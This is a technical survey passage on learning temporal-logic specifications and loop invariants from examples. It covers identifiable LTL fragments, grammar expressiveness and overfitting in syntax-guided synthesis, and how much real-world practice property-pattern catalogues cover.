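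Restricting how operators nest can also make a language identifiable when restricting which operators it contains is not enough. Fortin and colleagues use a strict version of U that ignores the present step, with ∧ but without ∨ or ¬. In this language, no finite set of traces separates X p from every formula of the form (X … X p) U p. A short trace can make such a formula true without testing its left side, so the trace does not limit how deeply X is nested there. If the language forbids U (and X, which is a special case of strict U) on the left of another U, it becomes identifiable over a fixed set of propositions, again provided that false cannot stand as a formula on its own.

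A soft preference for some formulas, which excludes none, can also help. Ten Cate and colleagues compare characterising sets with characteristic samples, which only have to work for one particular learner. A sample is characteristic if the learner returns the target when given that sample, and still does when more correctly labelled traces are added. Full LTL over finite traces has such samples for a learner that tries formulas in a fixed order and returns the first that fits. Only finitely many formulas come before the target in that order, and the sample needs at most one trace to rule out each one that is not equivalent to the target. If the learner tries shorter formulas first, it never reaches p ∨ Xⁿ p when p fits the examples.

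The negative results are therefore less damaging than they look for a learner with a sensible order. But the person choosing the examples has to know that order, and nothing in the sample proves that the learner has reached the right formula. With a characterising set, the labels alone are enough to identify the formula, provided that the target belongs to the fragment.

### What the identifiable fragments can express

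Raha, Roy and colleagues (2026), in *A Scalable Anytime Algorithm for Learning Fragments of Linear Temporal Logic*, list eight formulas that are common in practice. Checking them against the six fragments gives an even split:

| In an identifiable fragment | In none of them |
|---|---|
| G ¬p | G(q → G ¬p) |
| F p | G ¬p ∨ F(p ∧ F q) |
| G p | G(q → G p) |
| F r ∨ F p ∨ F q | G ¬p ∨ F(p ∧ F q) ∨ G ¬s ∨ F(r ∧ F s) |

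Each formula on the left concerns one proposition or joins such statements with "or". In those on the right, whether one event is allowed or required depends on another, and no identifiable fragment can express that. Only the fragments with ∧ or ∨ can mention two propositions, and in both, the only formula that holds of the one-step trace "wait" is *true*. A conditional rule also holds of that trace, because its condition never arises, but it is not equivalent to *true*, so neither fragment can express it. For the same reason, neither can express the Response template or the robot's delivery rule.

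Identifiable fragments handle sequences better. In Raha and colleagues' example, a robot must collect rubbish in an office (o), then reach a container (c), and never enter a wet area (w), which they write as F(o ∧ F X c) ∧ G ¬w. After a dummy first step, the fragment with F̂, X and ∧ can express the first half as F̂(o ∧ F̂ c), and the fragment with F and ¬ can express G ¬w. No identifiable fragment can express the whole task, because it needs both ∧ and ¬. A user could still teach the two halves separately, but would have to label the traces once for each half.

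### Identifiable does not mean easy to learn

Even when good examples exist, a program may need a long time to find a small formula that fits them. In *Learning temporal formulas from examples is hard*, Mascle, Fijalkow and Lagarde prove that deciding whether a fragment contains a fitting formula of size at most k is NP-complete for almost all fragments, so no algorithm can do it in polynomial time unless P = NP. The exceptions are the fragment with G and ∧, and fragments whose operators all come from {F, G, X} or all from {∧, ∨}. The fragment with F and ∨ is also an exception if the set of possible steps is fixed in advance.

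These exceptions do not match the identifiable fragments. The fragment with only X and ∧ is identifiable, but finding its smallest fitting formula is NP-hard even with a single accepted trace. Suppose that trace has "a" at every step, and each rejected trace has "b" at some steps. The learner has to choose the fewest positions such that every rejected trace has a "b" in at least one of them, which is the set cover problem. Mascle and colleagues give a fast greedy algorithm whose formula is at most about log n times the size of the smallest, where n is the number of rejected traces. They prove that no polynomial-time algorithm can do substantially better unless P = NP.

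The fragment with F, G and X can be learned in polynomial time but is not identifiable. It contains G X p, which no finite trace satisfies because the last step has no successor, and no finite set of examples can distinguish that formula from all formulas of the form Xⁿ p.

The learning problem for X and ∧ is hard only because the formula must be small. Finding some formula that fits is easy, because the learner can take the conjunction of everything that is true at the same position in all the accepted traces. If any formula in the fragment fits the labels, this conjunction does too. Given a characterising set, the conjunction must be equivalent to the target, so the learner doesn't need to search for a smallest formula. It needs that search only when the examples fit several non-equivalent formulas and it uses size to choose between them.

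Bordais, Neider and Roy, in *The Complexity of Learning LTL, CTL and ATL Formulas*, trace the difficulty of learning to binary operators, which join two formulas. They prove that unlimited use of any one of fourteen such operators, ten logical and four temporal, makes learning NP-hard. If formulas may contain only a fixed number of the logical operators and none of the temporal ones, such as U, learning needs only logarithmic space, and therefore polynomial time. Without binary operators, every formula reduces to some number of X's, at most two operators drawn from F and G, and a proposition or its negation. The number of candidates therefore grows in proportion to the number of propositions times the size limit. Allowing a fixed number of binary logical operators increases this number but keeps it polynomial.

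This restriction allows more real specifications than the identifiable fragments do. Response needs only one binary operator. Bordais and colleagues also mention "mode-target" specifications, which require a system that settles into a certain mode to settle into one of that mode's targets. These fit under a fixed cap if the number of modes and targets is fixed. The robot's delivery rule does not qualify because it uses U, though Bordais and colleagues conjecture that allowing a limited number of temporal binary operators would do no harm.

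### A fragment chosen for speed

Raha and colleagues chose their fragment, directed LTL, to make the search fast. A directed formula describes a sequence of time steps at which certain propositions are true or false. Each next step in the sequence comes either exactly n steps later (Xⁿ) or at least n steps later (F Xⁿ). For example, F((p ∧ q) ∧ F X² ¬p) means that p and q are both true at some step and p is false at some step at least two later.

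Chains are quick to extend because the program stores, for each formula and each trace, the positions where the last link can fall. To add a link, it checks only later positions where the new condition holds, without evaluating the whole formula again. A second procedure joins promising formulas with ∧ and ∨ and scores each result by how many traces it classifies correctly, with a penalty for size. The program also builds mirror-image formulas with G by swapping the accepted and rejected traces. It can stop at any time and return the smallest fitting formula found so far. According to the paper, the tool, Scarlet, constructs formulas ten times larger than earlier methods could.

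Raha and colleagues prove that every formula built from F, X, ∧ and ∨ is equivalent to a combination of directed formulas. For example, F p ∧ F q is not directed because it leaves the order open, but it is equivalent to F(p ∧ F q) ∨ F(q ∧ F p). If the search were not limited to the most promising candidates, it would find a fitting formula whenever there is one that does not nest F and G inside each other. This guarantee does not extend to targets such as Response, which puts an F inside a G, and the search excludes U.

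Directed LTL is not identifiable, since F(p ∧ q) and all its alternating rivals are directed formulas. Nor does it prevent overfitting on small samples. In the example of the rubbish-collecting robot, with h for the hallway, the user accepts one trace and rejects three:

- accepted: "h; h; h; h; o; h; c; h"
- rejected: "h; h; h; h; c; h; o; h; h"
- rejected: "h; h; h; h; h; o; w; c; h; h; h"
- rejected: "h; h; h; h; h; w; o; w; c; w; w"

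Raha and colleagues give F(o ∧ F X c) ∧ G ¬w, which has ten nodes, as a formula that fits the four traces. X⁴ o fits them too, with only five nodes. It means only that the robot is in the office at the fifth step, and it is in the first batch of directed formulas the program generates. One more accepted trace, with the office visit at a different step, would rule it out.

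## Loop invariants learned with six nested grammars

Proofs about fragments show which formulas can be identified from examples, but not how much a richer language hurts a tool's performance in practice. Padhi and colleagues measured this by running five tools that learn loop invariants on the same 180 problems with six grammars, each containing all the expressions of the one before. Loop invariants describe the values of a program's variables and contain no temporal operators.

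### Invariants and counterexamples

A loop invariant is a statement that is true before and after every pass through a loop. Fan, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *LimICE*, list three conditions it must meet to prove something about the program:

- It is true when the loop begins.
- If it is true before a pass through the loop, it is true afterwards.
- When the loop ends, it implies the result that the programmer wants to prove.

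An invariant that meets all three conditions proves the result for every run, however many times the loop repeats. No algorithm can find one for every program, but checking a proposed invariant is easier. An SMT solver, a program that decides whether formulas about numbers and other data can be true, tests the three conditions. If one fails, the solver gives variable values that show why.

Padhi and colleagues studied tools for syntax-guided synthesis (SyGuS), in which the user supplies a logical specification and a grammar of allowed answers. The tools use counterexample-guided inductive synthesis (CEGIS), in which a learner starts with no examples. In each round, the learner proposes an expression that fits all the examples it has so far. A verifier then either proves the expression correct or returns a counterexample, which the learner adds to its examples for the next round.

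Fan and colleagues distinguish three kinds of counterexample for invariants. The first is a starting state that the candidate wrongly rejects. The second is a final state that the candidate accepts even though its result is wrong. The third is a pair of states one loop iteration apart, where the candidate accepts the earlier state and rejects the later one. This pair requires the next candidate to reject the earlier state or accept both, but it doesn't label either state.

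Overfitting has a narrower meaning here than in the rest of this subject, because a CEGIS tool never returns an invariant that the verifier has refuted. The learner overfits when it proposes an expression that fits the examples but fails the specification. The tool then needs another round, but its final answer is still correct.

### Five tools and 180 problems

The six grammars all allow "and", "or" and "not", along with integer constants and the program's variables. Each adds something to the one above it:

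| Grammar | What it adds | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Equalities | = | x = y |
| Intervals | <, ≤, > and ≥ | x ≤ n |
| Octagons | addition and subtraction | x + 1 < n |
| Polyhedra | multiplication by a constant | 2x ≤ y |
| Polynomials | multiplication of variables | xy = n |
| Peano | other integer arithmetic, such as remainders | x mod 2 = 0 |

Of the 180 problems, 127 came from the invariant track of the 2018 SyGuS competition, and the rest came from a software verification competition and earlier papers. The five tools (LoopInvGen, CVC4, EUSolver, SketchAC and Stoch) search in very different ways. Stoch, for example, searches at random, while LoopInvGen enumerates small conditions and learns how to combine them. Each tool had 30 minutes for each problem in each grammar, for a total of 5,400 runs.

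For every tool, the number of failures first fell as the grammar grew and then rose. It fell because a richer grammar can express invariants that a poorer one cannot. Some of the later failures were on problems that the same tool had solved with a smaller grammar. With the Polyhedra grammar, CVC4 failed on 21 problems that it could solve with a smaller one. It solved 18 of them with Intervals, 10 with Octagons and 4 with Equalities. LoopInvGen could no longer solve 10 problems once the grammar allowed multiplication of variables.

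CVC4's losses are odd because the Octagons grammar can already express everything the Polyhedra grammar can. For example, it can write 3x as x + x + x. The new operator in Polyhedra only shortens some formulas and increases the number of formulas of each size, so a grammar can become harder to search without becoming more expressive.

### More expressions or more rounds

A richer grammar can slow a tool by giving the learner more expressions to try in each round, or by requiring more rounds because more wrong expressions fit the examples. To separate these effects, Padhi and colleagues recorded every candidate that LoopInvGen proposed, then compared successful runs on the same problem with different grammars.

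In 65% of these pairs, the run with the richer grammar was slower. Of these slower runs, 67% needed the same number of rounds as the run with the simpler grammar, 27% needed more and 6% needed fewer. So most of the slowdowns came from a larger search and showed no sign of overfitting. In the 27% that needed more rounds, both the larger search and overfitting may have contributed.

They also found that the richer grammar was slower in 79% of the pairs where it needed more rounds. Together, these percentages imply that it needed more rounds in about 22% of all pairs. It did so in 27% of the pairs where it was slower and about 13% of the others. Extra rounds are therefore associated with slower runs, but they don't explain most of them.

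This comparison leaves out failed runs because nobody knows how many rounds they would have needed. It therefore can't show how many of the failures with the richer grammars came from overfitting. It also covers only one of the five tools.

### One loop in six grammars

The problem fib_19 shows both effects. Its program has four integer variables:

```
assume 0 ≤ m ≤ n
x = 0; y = m
while x < n:
    x = x + 1
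    if x > m: y = y + 1
assert y = n
```

The value of y stays at m until x has caught up with it. The two then rise together until they reach n. LoopInvGen found this invariant:

n ≥ y ∧ y ≥ x ∧ (m = y ∨ (x ≥ m ∧ x ≥ y))

The first two parts prove the result because x is at least n when the loop ends, so y lies between n and a value no smaller than n. The third part describes the two phases of the loop. Without it, some passes would not preserve the first two parts.

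| Grammar | Rounds | Seconds |
|---|---|---|
| Equalities | no solution | no solution |
| Intervals | 19 | 0.32 |
| Octagons | 57 | 2.49 |
| Polyhedra | 57 | 2.48 |
| Polynomials | 76 | 55.3 |
| Peano | 88 | 68.0 |

No invariant for this loop exists in the Equalities grammar. Suppose there were one, and let C be larger than every constant in it. With m = C + 2 and n = C + 3, the program passes through a state where x = C + 1 and y = C + 2, so the invariant must hold in that state. Changing x to C + 4 leaves the same variables equal, and still none equals a constant in the formula, so a formula built only from equalities must hold in the new state too. In that state the loop has ended but y is not n, so the formula cannot prove that y = n when the loop ends.

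The Intervals grammar is enough, since the invariant only compares variables, without arithmetic. The later grammars add nothing useful for this problem, yet the number of rounds rises from 19 to 88. LoopInvGen reached exactly the same invariant with Polyhedra and with Peano, but took 31 more rounds with Peano. On the way it tried conditions such as x²y > 1, which happened to fit the examples but have nothing to do with the loop.

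From Intervals to Peano, the time grew about 210-fold and the number of rounds less than fivefold, so the average round took about 46 times as long. Most of the extra time went to searching within rounds, even though the example was chosen to illustrate overfitting. Later rounds are slower partly because they have more examples to fit, so the effects of more rounds and slower rounds can't be fully separated.

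### Counting the wrong candidates

Padhi and colleagues define the potential for overfitting, Ω, as the number of expressions in the grammar that agree with every example in a set Z but do not satisfy the specification. This is the number of incorrect expressions in the version space.

If one grammar contains another, the larger grammar's Ω is at least as large for the same problem and examples, because any wrong expression that fits the examples in the smaller grammar is also in the larger one.

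The theorem holds whether or not the smaller grammar contains a correct answer. On fib_19, Equalities has an Ω no larger than that of Intervals, but it can't solve the problem.

Taken literally, the measure also can't distinguish the six grammars. If a wrong expression e fits the examples, adding pairs of negations, as in "not not e", produces infinitely many other wrong expressions that fit, so Ω is either zero or infinite. With a limit on expression size, Ω becomes informative because it counts only the wrong expressions that a tool might reach before a correct one.

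### The no-free-lunch theorem

Their other main result concerns the number of counterexamples. Let X be the set of possible inputs and Y the set of possible outputs, both finite. A problem is m-learnable by a particular learner if some choice of at most m counterexamples leads that learner to a correct answer. This is a generous definition, since the verifier may choose the most helpful counterexamples. The proof counts what the learner can have seen:

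1. A history of i counterexamples is an ordered list of i different inputs, each with an output. There are |X|!/(|X| − i)! lists of inputs and |Y|^i ways to assign outputs to each.
2. Adding these up for i from 0 to m gives t, the total number of possible histories.
3. The learner is deterministic, so it proposes at most one function after each history, and at most t functions overall.
4. If the grammar can express more than t functions, the learner never proposes at least one of them within m counterexamples. Take a specification that only this function satisfies. The problem has a solution in the grammar, but this learner needs more than m counterexamples to find it.

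A different learner could solve that problem without any counterexamples by proposing the right function first. The theorem shows that every learner does badly on some problem if the grammar is rich enough, but the problem need not be the same for every learner.

With ten possible inputs and yes-or-no outputs, there are 1,024 functions but only 381 histories of at most two counterexamples. So every learner that uses a grammar with all 1,024 functions needs at least three counterexamples for some of them. The theorem doesn't guarantee more than three, because there are 6,141 histories of at most three. This lower bound grows roughly with the logarithm of the number of functions, like the upper bound for random examples derived earlier.

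Padhi and colleagues illustrate the theorem with the stronger claim that, if the grammar can express every function from X to Y, every learner has some problem that requires all |X| examples. This doesn't follow from the theorem, since with three inputs, two outputs and m = 2, there are 31 histories but only 8 functions. The claim is also false for specifications that single out one function, as those in the proof do. The learner below finds any of the eight functions with at most two helpful counterexamples. Each function is written as its outputs on inputs 1, 2 and 3.

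| Counterexamples so far | Next proposal |
|---|---|
| none | 000 |
| input 1 gives 1 | 111 |
| input 2 gives 1 | 010 |
| input 3 gives 1 | 001 |
| input 1 gives 1, then input 2 gives 0 | 100 |
| input 1 gives 1, then input 3 gives 0 | 110 |
| input 2 gives 1, then input 3 gives 1 | 011 |
| input 3 gives 1, then input 1 gives 1 | 101 |

The stricter goal of excluding every rival function, whatever the learner does, requires all three examples. A companion theorem shows that if the grammar can express more functions than there are sets of m examples, at least one function has no teaching set of size m, so wrong candidates remain after any m examples of it.

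### Why the infinite versions don't apply

The variables in these problems are integers, so there are infinitely many possible inputs. Padhi and colleagues extend both theorems to infinite sets of inputs if the grammar can express uncountably many functions (more than there are natural numbers).

No ordinary grammar meets this condition, because an expression is a finite string of symbols, and a finite or countable set of symbols has only countably many finite strings. This is true even of the six grammars, which allow every integer as a constant. A language would need uncountably many symbols, such as a separate name for every real number, and no program could write those down. The infinite theorems are correct, but they don't apply to any of the grammars in the experiment.

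A better proof could not remove the condition either. In any grammar with countably many yes-or-no functions, including "true" and "false", every other function is true of some inputs and false of others. Because there are infinitely many inputs, each of these functions has infinitely many pairs of one true input and one false input. The learner and the verifier can therefore share a table that assigns a different pair to each function. The learner proposes "false" and receives the first input of the pair, proposes "true" and receives the second, and then looks up the function in the table. Two counterexamples are always enough to identify the correct function. Real verifiers do not choose counterexamples this way, but the definition of learnability allows it.

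Limiting the integers to a finite range, as computers do, would allow us to use the finite theorem, but it would also make all six grammars equally expressive. Even the Equalities grammar could express every possible function, by listing each accepted state as "x = 3 and y = 5 and so on" and joining the descriptions with "or". The theorem therefore can't explain why one grammar took 19 rounds and another 88. The difference comes from which functions have short expressions, because a tool tries those first.

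### Running the grammars in parallel

One remedy, which Padhi and colleagues call PLearn, is to run several copies of a tool at once, each with a different grammar, and accept the first solution. For a problem in the Polyhedra grammar, it runs four copies, one each for Equalities, Intervals, Octagons and Polyhedra. Any solution from a smaller grammar is also valid in the larger one, and the verifier has already checked it.

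With PLearn, the five tools failed less often at each level of expressiveness, and failures tended to decrease as the grammar grew. Users could therefore choose a more expressive grammar and still solve the problems that a less expressive one solves. But some of the improvement may come from extra computing time, since PLearn gave each copy its own 30 minutes, for up to six times the total. The extra computation is a bigger problem for tools that already run in parallel, such as SketchAC, which uses nine threads.

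### Hybrid enumeration

The second remedy, hybrid enumeration, gets a similar effect from a single copy. Many synthesis tools try expressions in order of size, whereas hybrid enumeration orders them by both size and grammar. It estimates that a grammar with c components (operators, variables and constants) has c^k expressions of size k, and it searches the combinations of grammar and size with the lowest estimates first.

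Suppose a small grammar has 6 components and a larger one has 10. The search first tries expressions of size 2 in the small grammar (6² = 36), then size 2 in the large one (10² = 100), size 3 in the small one (6³ = 216), size 3 in the large one (10³ = 1,000) and size 4 in the small one (6⁴ = 1,296). It stores the expressions it builds and reuses them in larger ones, and never builds the same expression twice. If the grammar contains a solution within the size limit, the search eventually finds it.

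The smaller grammars thus become a soft preference instead of a hard restriction. They delay expressions with unusual operators but exclude none. Some temporal logic learners also widen their search in stages.

Padhi and colleagues built hybrid enumeration into LoopInvGen. The modified tool also failed less often as the grammar grew, and its median running time was 0.97 to 1.04 times the original's. With the Peano grammar, PLearn used a median of 5.49 times as much total computing time. Extra computing power therefore can't explain the benefit of hybrid enumeration.

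On the 127 problems in the 2018 competition's invariant track, the version of LoopInvGen that had won the track solved 115 in 2,191 seconds, and the new version solved 117 in 429 seconds. No competitor had solved the two additional problems. The main gain is speed, since the number of solved problems rose by less than 2%. *On Scaling Data-Driven Loop Invariant Inference* (2019) reports that LoopInvGen came second to CVC4 in the 2019 competition.

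### Grammars chosen by machine

Both remedies need someone to supply the nested grammars. Later researchers tried to find a good small grammar automatically. *Grammar Filtering For Syntax-Guided Synthesis* (Morton, Hallahan and colleagues, 2020) cites the overfitting result as a reason why removing operators is delicate. Its neural network predicts which functions a problem needs, and the system removes two that seem unnecessary and time-consuming. If the reduced grammar doesn't produce a solution in time, the system goes back to the full one. On string problems from the 2019 competition, this cut CVC4's total time by 47.65% and let it solve one more problem.

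Li, Polgreen and colleagues evolved grammars for whole families of problems in *Genetic Algorithms for Searching a Matrix of Metagrammars for Synthesis* (2023). They started from 60 random grammars, kept the 15 best in each generation, and combined and mutated them for 100 generations. With the resulting grammars, the solver CVC5 solved 840 of 940 problems, compared with 399 using the full grammar. It solved 449 problems that it had not solved with the full grammar, and failed on 8 that it had. An earlier search for grammars by gradient descent, in *Gradient Descent over Metagrammars for Syntax-Guided Synthesis* (2020), solved only 1.4 times as many problems as the default.

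This effect is much larger than any Padhi and colleagues found, but it isn't evidence of less overfitting. Li and colleagues measured problems solved and time in seconds, not rounds. Of the net gain of 441 problems, 422 came from programming by example, where the specification is only a list of inputs and outputs. A program counts as a solution there if it fits the list, even if it doesn't do what the user wanted on other inputs. On linear integer arithmetic problems, which are the closest to the invariant experiment, the evolved grammar and the full grammar each solved 5 of 50.

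### Grammars built from a language model's guesses

More recent systems use language models to decide where to search. In *HYSYNTH* (2024), a language model attempts the problem several times, and the rules that appear in its attempts receive better weights in a search through the full grammar. *Guided Tensor Lifting* (2025) builds a probabilistic grammar of templates from about ten wrong answers, on the assumption that the right answer resembles them. Both systems adapt their search preferences to each problem, while hybrid enumeration uses the same order for all problems with the same grammars.

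Language models have also overtaken the older tools at finding invariants. LimICE, a system by Fan and colleagues, uses a model to generate simple conditions and then searches for short combinations of them. It solved 349 of 367 linear arithmetic problems, at least 86 more than LoopInvGen or any other tested method that didn't use a language model. *Automatic Generation of Formal Specification and Verification Annotations Using LLMs* (2026) reports that a combination of reasoning models and SMT solvers found a correct invariant for every program in a well-known set of 133 C programs.

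These systems still rely on a verifier. In *Loop Invariant Generation* (2025), a reasoning model proposes an invariant and an SMT solver tests it against the same three conditions. LimICE still restricts the form of its answers, and it falls back on an older decision-tree learner when the language model's suggestions are not enough. The LimICE paper gives another reason to avoid accumulating counterexamples, which is that too many can over-constrain the search. LimICE therefore builds an invariant one part at a time. Each new part has to exclude only one of the bad final states, and LimICE then discards the counterexamples it has dealt with.

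### Learning without a verifier

An SMT solver checks every candidate and refutes the wrong ones. In passive learning from a few traces labeled by a person, nobody checks the candidate, and the learner returns the first formula that fits. Extra wrong candidates, which add some rounds to LoopInvGen's search, can then lead to a wrong specification.

Padhi and colleagues exclude programming by example from their theory because the list of examples is the whole specification. Every program that fits the list is then correct by definition, so the potential for overfitting is zero. *Automatic Programming* (2024) points out that the synthesised code can still overfit in the ordinary sense, whatever search method the tool uses.

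Without a verifier, running learners with different grammars in parallel can even do harm. Suppose one copy of the robot's learner has only the Response template and another has all of Declare. After the owner's first two labels, the Response copy is left with the wrong formula G(pickup → F deliver), and the system returns it if that copy finishes first. With only two labels, the copy with the smallest grammar may finish first because it cannot express the right formula. A verifier that could check formulas against the target would refute the Response copy's formula and eliminate that copy.

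Invariants are also easier to learn than specifications because many different invariants can prove the same result. For fib_19, adding "x ≥ 0" to the invariant above gives another that works just as well. A learner can stop at any of these invariants, but a user's specification has only one correct meaning. The number of rounds needed to learn an invariant may therefore understate the number of labels needed to learn a comparable specification.

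The part of the result that transfers best applies when a person acts as the verifier, reading each proposed specification and supplying a trace that it misclassifies. The difference between 19 and 88 rounds would matter much more when the verifier is a person than when it is a solver. But people can approve a wrong formula, so a correct answer is no longer guaranteed.

Xia, Deshmukh and colleagues (2023) describe an intermediate case in *Data-Driven Template-Free Invariant Generation*. Their learner treats an invariant as a classifier that separates the states seen in recorded runs from states presumed to be unreachable. It then monitors further runs and revises the invariant whenever a run contradicts it. Like accepted traces, these runs can't expose an invariant that is too permissive, because they never visit unreachable states.

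### The evidence from programming by example

Padhi and colleagues cite one piece of evidence that widening grammars help without a verifier. They write that *WebRelate* (Inala and Singh, 2017) searched increasingly expressive languages, which let it use significantly fewer examples and find programs that generalised better. WebRelate fills in spreadsheets from websites. A user supplies the web address for one row, and the system learns a program that builds the addresses for the other rows.

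The system searches four nested languages, starting with the smallest. In that one, a program must produce each word of the address whole, either by copying it from the spreadsheet or as fixed text. The second language also lets a program copy several words at once, the third lets it assemble a word from several copied pieces, and the largest lets it combine anything. One of the paper's examples shows why this order could help. For a row with the currencies EUR and USD, the address ends in "eur-usd-historical-data". A program in the largest language could copy the "d" of "data" from the end of "USD". The smallest language excludes this program, which fits the first row but would write "rata" on the next, where the second currency is INR.

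However, Inala and Singh measured only how the nested languages affected speed. The system learned each of 62 address tasks in under a second with all four languages, but finished 28 within two minutes with only the largest. They did not compare how many examples the two versions needed. None of the tasks required the largest language, so the experiment also doesn't show what happens when the smaller languages don't contain the target.

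They did measure a reduction in examples, but it came from a different technique. The system can get a list of plausible addresses for the unlabelled rows, usually from a search engine, and reject any program whose output for those rows is not on the list. With this check, 85% of the tasks needed only one example, compared with 29% without it. Both versions used all four nested languages, so the difference does not measure the effect of nesting. It suggests that information about unlabelled inputs can partly substitute for a verifier.

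Krogmeier and Madhusudan (2025), in *Synthesizing DSLs for Few-Shot Learning*, use held-out examples to choose the grammar. They start with practice problems from one field, each with training examples and test examples. They look for a grammar in which the smallest expressions that fit each problem's training examples also fit its test examples. If a wrong expression fits the training examples, the grammar must either exclude it or make it longer than a correct one.

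Krogmeier and Madhusudan prove that an algorithm can construct such a grammar, or report that none exists, for a large class of languages when size is measured by expression depth. They describe the problem as algorithmically very complex. The guarantee covers only the practice problems, so the grammar may still exclude the target on a new problem.

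## Property pattern catalogues and how much of practice they cover

Restricting a learner to a short list of templates reduces the number of examples it needs only if the target is on the list, which depends on what people want to specify. Several research groups have collected specifications from practice and counted how many fit a catalogue of patterns, which are templates with notes on when to use them. They built these catalogues to help engineers write formulas, not to restrict learning programs. Of the twelve entries in Neider and Roy's comparison of LTL learners, ten search full LTL and none searches a catalogue. The counts still give a rough idea of how often a learner restricted to such a list could not express its target.

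### Eight patterns and five scopes

*Patterns in Property Specifications for Finite-State Verification* (Dwyer, Avrunin and Corbett, 1999) presents a catalogue that many later ones build on. It is meant for users of tools that check a formula against every behaviour of a finite model of a system. One example is the requirement that a lift arrive at a floor at most twice between a call from that floor and the doors opening there. The LTL formula for this requirement has five U operators, nested one inside another. In the catalogue, it is the Bounded Existence pattern with the scope "between call and open".

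A pattern specifies what must happen, and a scope specifies the part of the trace in which it must happen. The table lists each pattern and the number of times it occurred in a survey by Dwyer and colleagues.

| Pattern | Requirement within the scope | Specifications |
|---|---|---|
| Response | an S follows every P | 245 |
| Universality | P is true at every step | 119 |
| Absence | P is true at no step | 85 |
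| Existence | P is true at some step | 26 |
| Precedence | no P comes before the first S | 26 |
| Response Chain | one sequence of events follows another | 8 |
| Precedence Chain | one sequence of events comes before another | 1 |
| Bounded Existence | P occurs a limited number of times | 1 |
| no match | | 44 |

The five scopes are the whole trace (globally), before R, after Q, between Q and R, and after Q until R. *Property Pattern Mappings for LTL*, the catalogue's list of formulas, has a version of each pattern for each scope. The global version of Response is short:

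G(P → F S)

Between Q and R, it becomes

G((Q ∧ ¬R ∧ F R) → ((P → (¬R U (S ∧ ¬R))) U R))

The condition picks out every step where Q is true and R comes later. From that step on, every P that occurs before R must lead to an S before R. If "depart" is Q and "return" is R, the Between formula requires the delivery robot to deliver whatever it picks up on a trip before it returns. The trace "depart; pickup; return; deliver" satisfies the global formula but violates the Between formula. The trace "pickup; wait" violates the global formula but satisfies the Between formula, because no trip takes place. The Between scope also does not cover a trip that never ends, whereas "after depart until return" does.

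The Between formula has 17 nodes as written. Roy and Huang's program was already generating millions of formulas at size limits about half that, so a search by size is unlikely to reach it. But with ten events, there are only 10 × 9 × 8 × 7 = 5,040 ways to fill the template's four blanks. A list of templates can therefore include large formulas that any practical size limit would exclude.

### The survey of 555 specifications

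Dwyer and colleagues collected 555 specifications from at least 35 sources, on subjects from communication protocols to avionics and databases. They took some from published papers, requested others from researchers and mailing lists, and added student projects from two runs of Dwyer's course. They compared each specification with the catalogue by hand and found that 511, or 92%, matched one of its patterns.

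Some of these matches were looser than others. Dwyer and colleagues accepted any formula logically equivalent to a filled-in template, which is also the right test for a learner. About ten formulas were clearly wrong, and they counted those as matches if the writer's evident intention fitted a pattern. Another 49 specifications matched only because they added two variants of Response during the survey. In 41 of these, S must respond to P with no Z in between, as in the robot's delivery rule (where pickup is both P and Z). In the other 8, S must come at the next step. Without these variants, 462 specifications match, or 83%.

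The catalogue also affected what people wrote. Dwyer and colleagues, their collaborators and their students wrote 139 of the specifications after the catalogue existed, and all 139 matched a pattern. Of the other 416, 372 (89%) matched. The group used a scope other than global in 33% of its 139 later specifications, compared with 5% of the 165 it had written earlier.

The paper labels the 44 unmatched specifications "unknown" and doesn't describe what they required. Some may have been assume-guarantee properties, which require a component to behave correctly provided that its surroundings do, since Dwyer and colleagues were working on patterns for these. In *Events in Property Patterns*, Chechik and Păun filled another early gap by extending the patterns to changes in a variable's value. For example, "the door opens" is true only when the change happens, even if the door then stays open for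 many steps.

Response, Universality and Absence with global scope account for 392 of the 555 specifications, or 71%, so a learner could cover most of them with three templates. Without the two added variants of Response, they cover about 62%. With ten events, these three templates give 110 candidates. Adding Existence and Precedence and allowing all five scopes raises coverage to 81% and the number of candidates to 28,110. The number of examples required rises from 154 to 265, according to the bound for a finite hypothesis space with ε and δ both at 0.05.

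This calculation assumes that the learner returns a single pattern and puts one event in each blank. The catalogue also allows combinations of propositions in the blanks, which would increase both counts. Even so, it seems reasonable to require 111 extra examples to cover another fifth of the specifications.

### Robot missions on the ground and in space

*Specification Patterns for Robotic Missions* (Menghi, Tsigkanos and colleagues, 2019) presents a catalogue of 22 patterns for mobile robots, derived from 245 requirements written in ordinary English in the robotics literature. The patterns include visiting places in a given order, patrolling them, avoiding them and reacting to an event.

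They then tested the catalogue on 436 other English requirements, nearly all from 11 robot applications built with a tool called Spectra. Two of the researchers worked through the requirements independently. They could express 370 (85%) using the catalogue, but chose the same patterns for only 112. They considered another 102 ambiguous, and for the remaining 156 they chose different patterns despite seeing no ambiguity. So even when a catalogue contains a formula for a requirement, it may be unclear which formula is the right one, and a learner would need examples that distinguish the different readings.

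A second test used formulas that developers had already written. A script compared 1,216 formulas from Spectra with the catalogue and matched only 424 of them, or 35%, to a pattern or a simple combination of patterns. The final figure is much higher, for three reasons:

- 442 formulas were variations on the reaction patterns, and Menghi and colleagues added these variations to the catalogue.
- 129 used operators that refer to the past and matched a pattern once Menghi and colleagues had rewritten them.
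- 127 described only the initial state. They matched no pattern, but the final figure counts them as covered.

With 35 formulas from another source included, the patterns covered 1,154 of 1,251, again 92%. Menghi and colleagues did not count 69 complicated formulas that the patterns could express once the formulas were rewritten. A learner may return any equivalent formula, so for this purpose the 69 should count as covered and the 127 should not, which lowers coverage to 88%.

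Both 92% figures come from catalogues that the researchers had amended to suit the sample, so they are closer to a learner's score on its training examples than to its score on new ones. Etumi, Taylor and Farrell (2025) came closer to a test on new examples in *Towards A Catalogue of Requirement Patterns for Space Robotic Missions*. They collected 116 requirements from 14 sources on space systems, including Mars rovers and free-flying robots on the International Space Station, and compared them with the 28 patterns in Menghi's catalogue and a later extension. The existing patterns fitted 41 requirements, or 35%. Another 52 needed variants of existing patterns, 19 needed a new pattern or a variant of one, and Etumi and colleagues set aside the last 4 as possible new patterns.

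Most of the variants were small changes. Seven of the twelve kinds limited a pattern to one mode of the system, such as safe mode. Others required a response only when a condition becomes true, the distinction Chechik and Păun had drawn. If variants count as matches, coverage rises to 80%. Counting them this way is fair for an engineer, who can adjust a formula by hand, but a learner with a fixed list can't return a variant that isn't on it.

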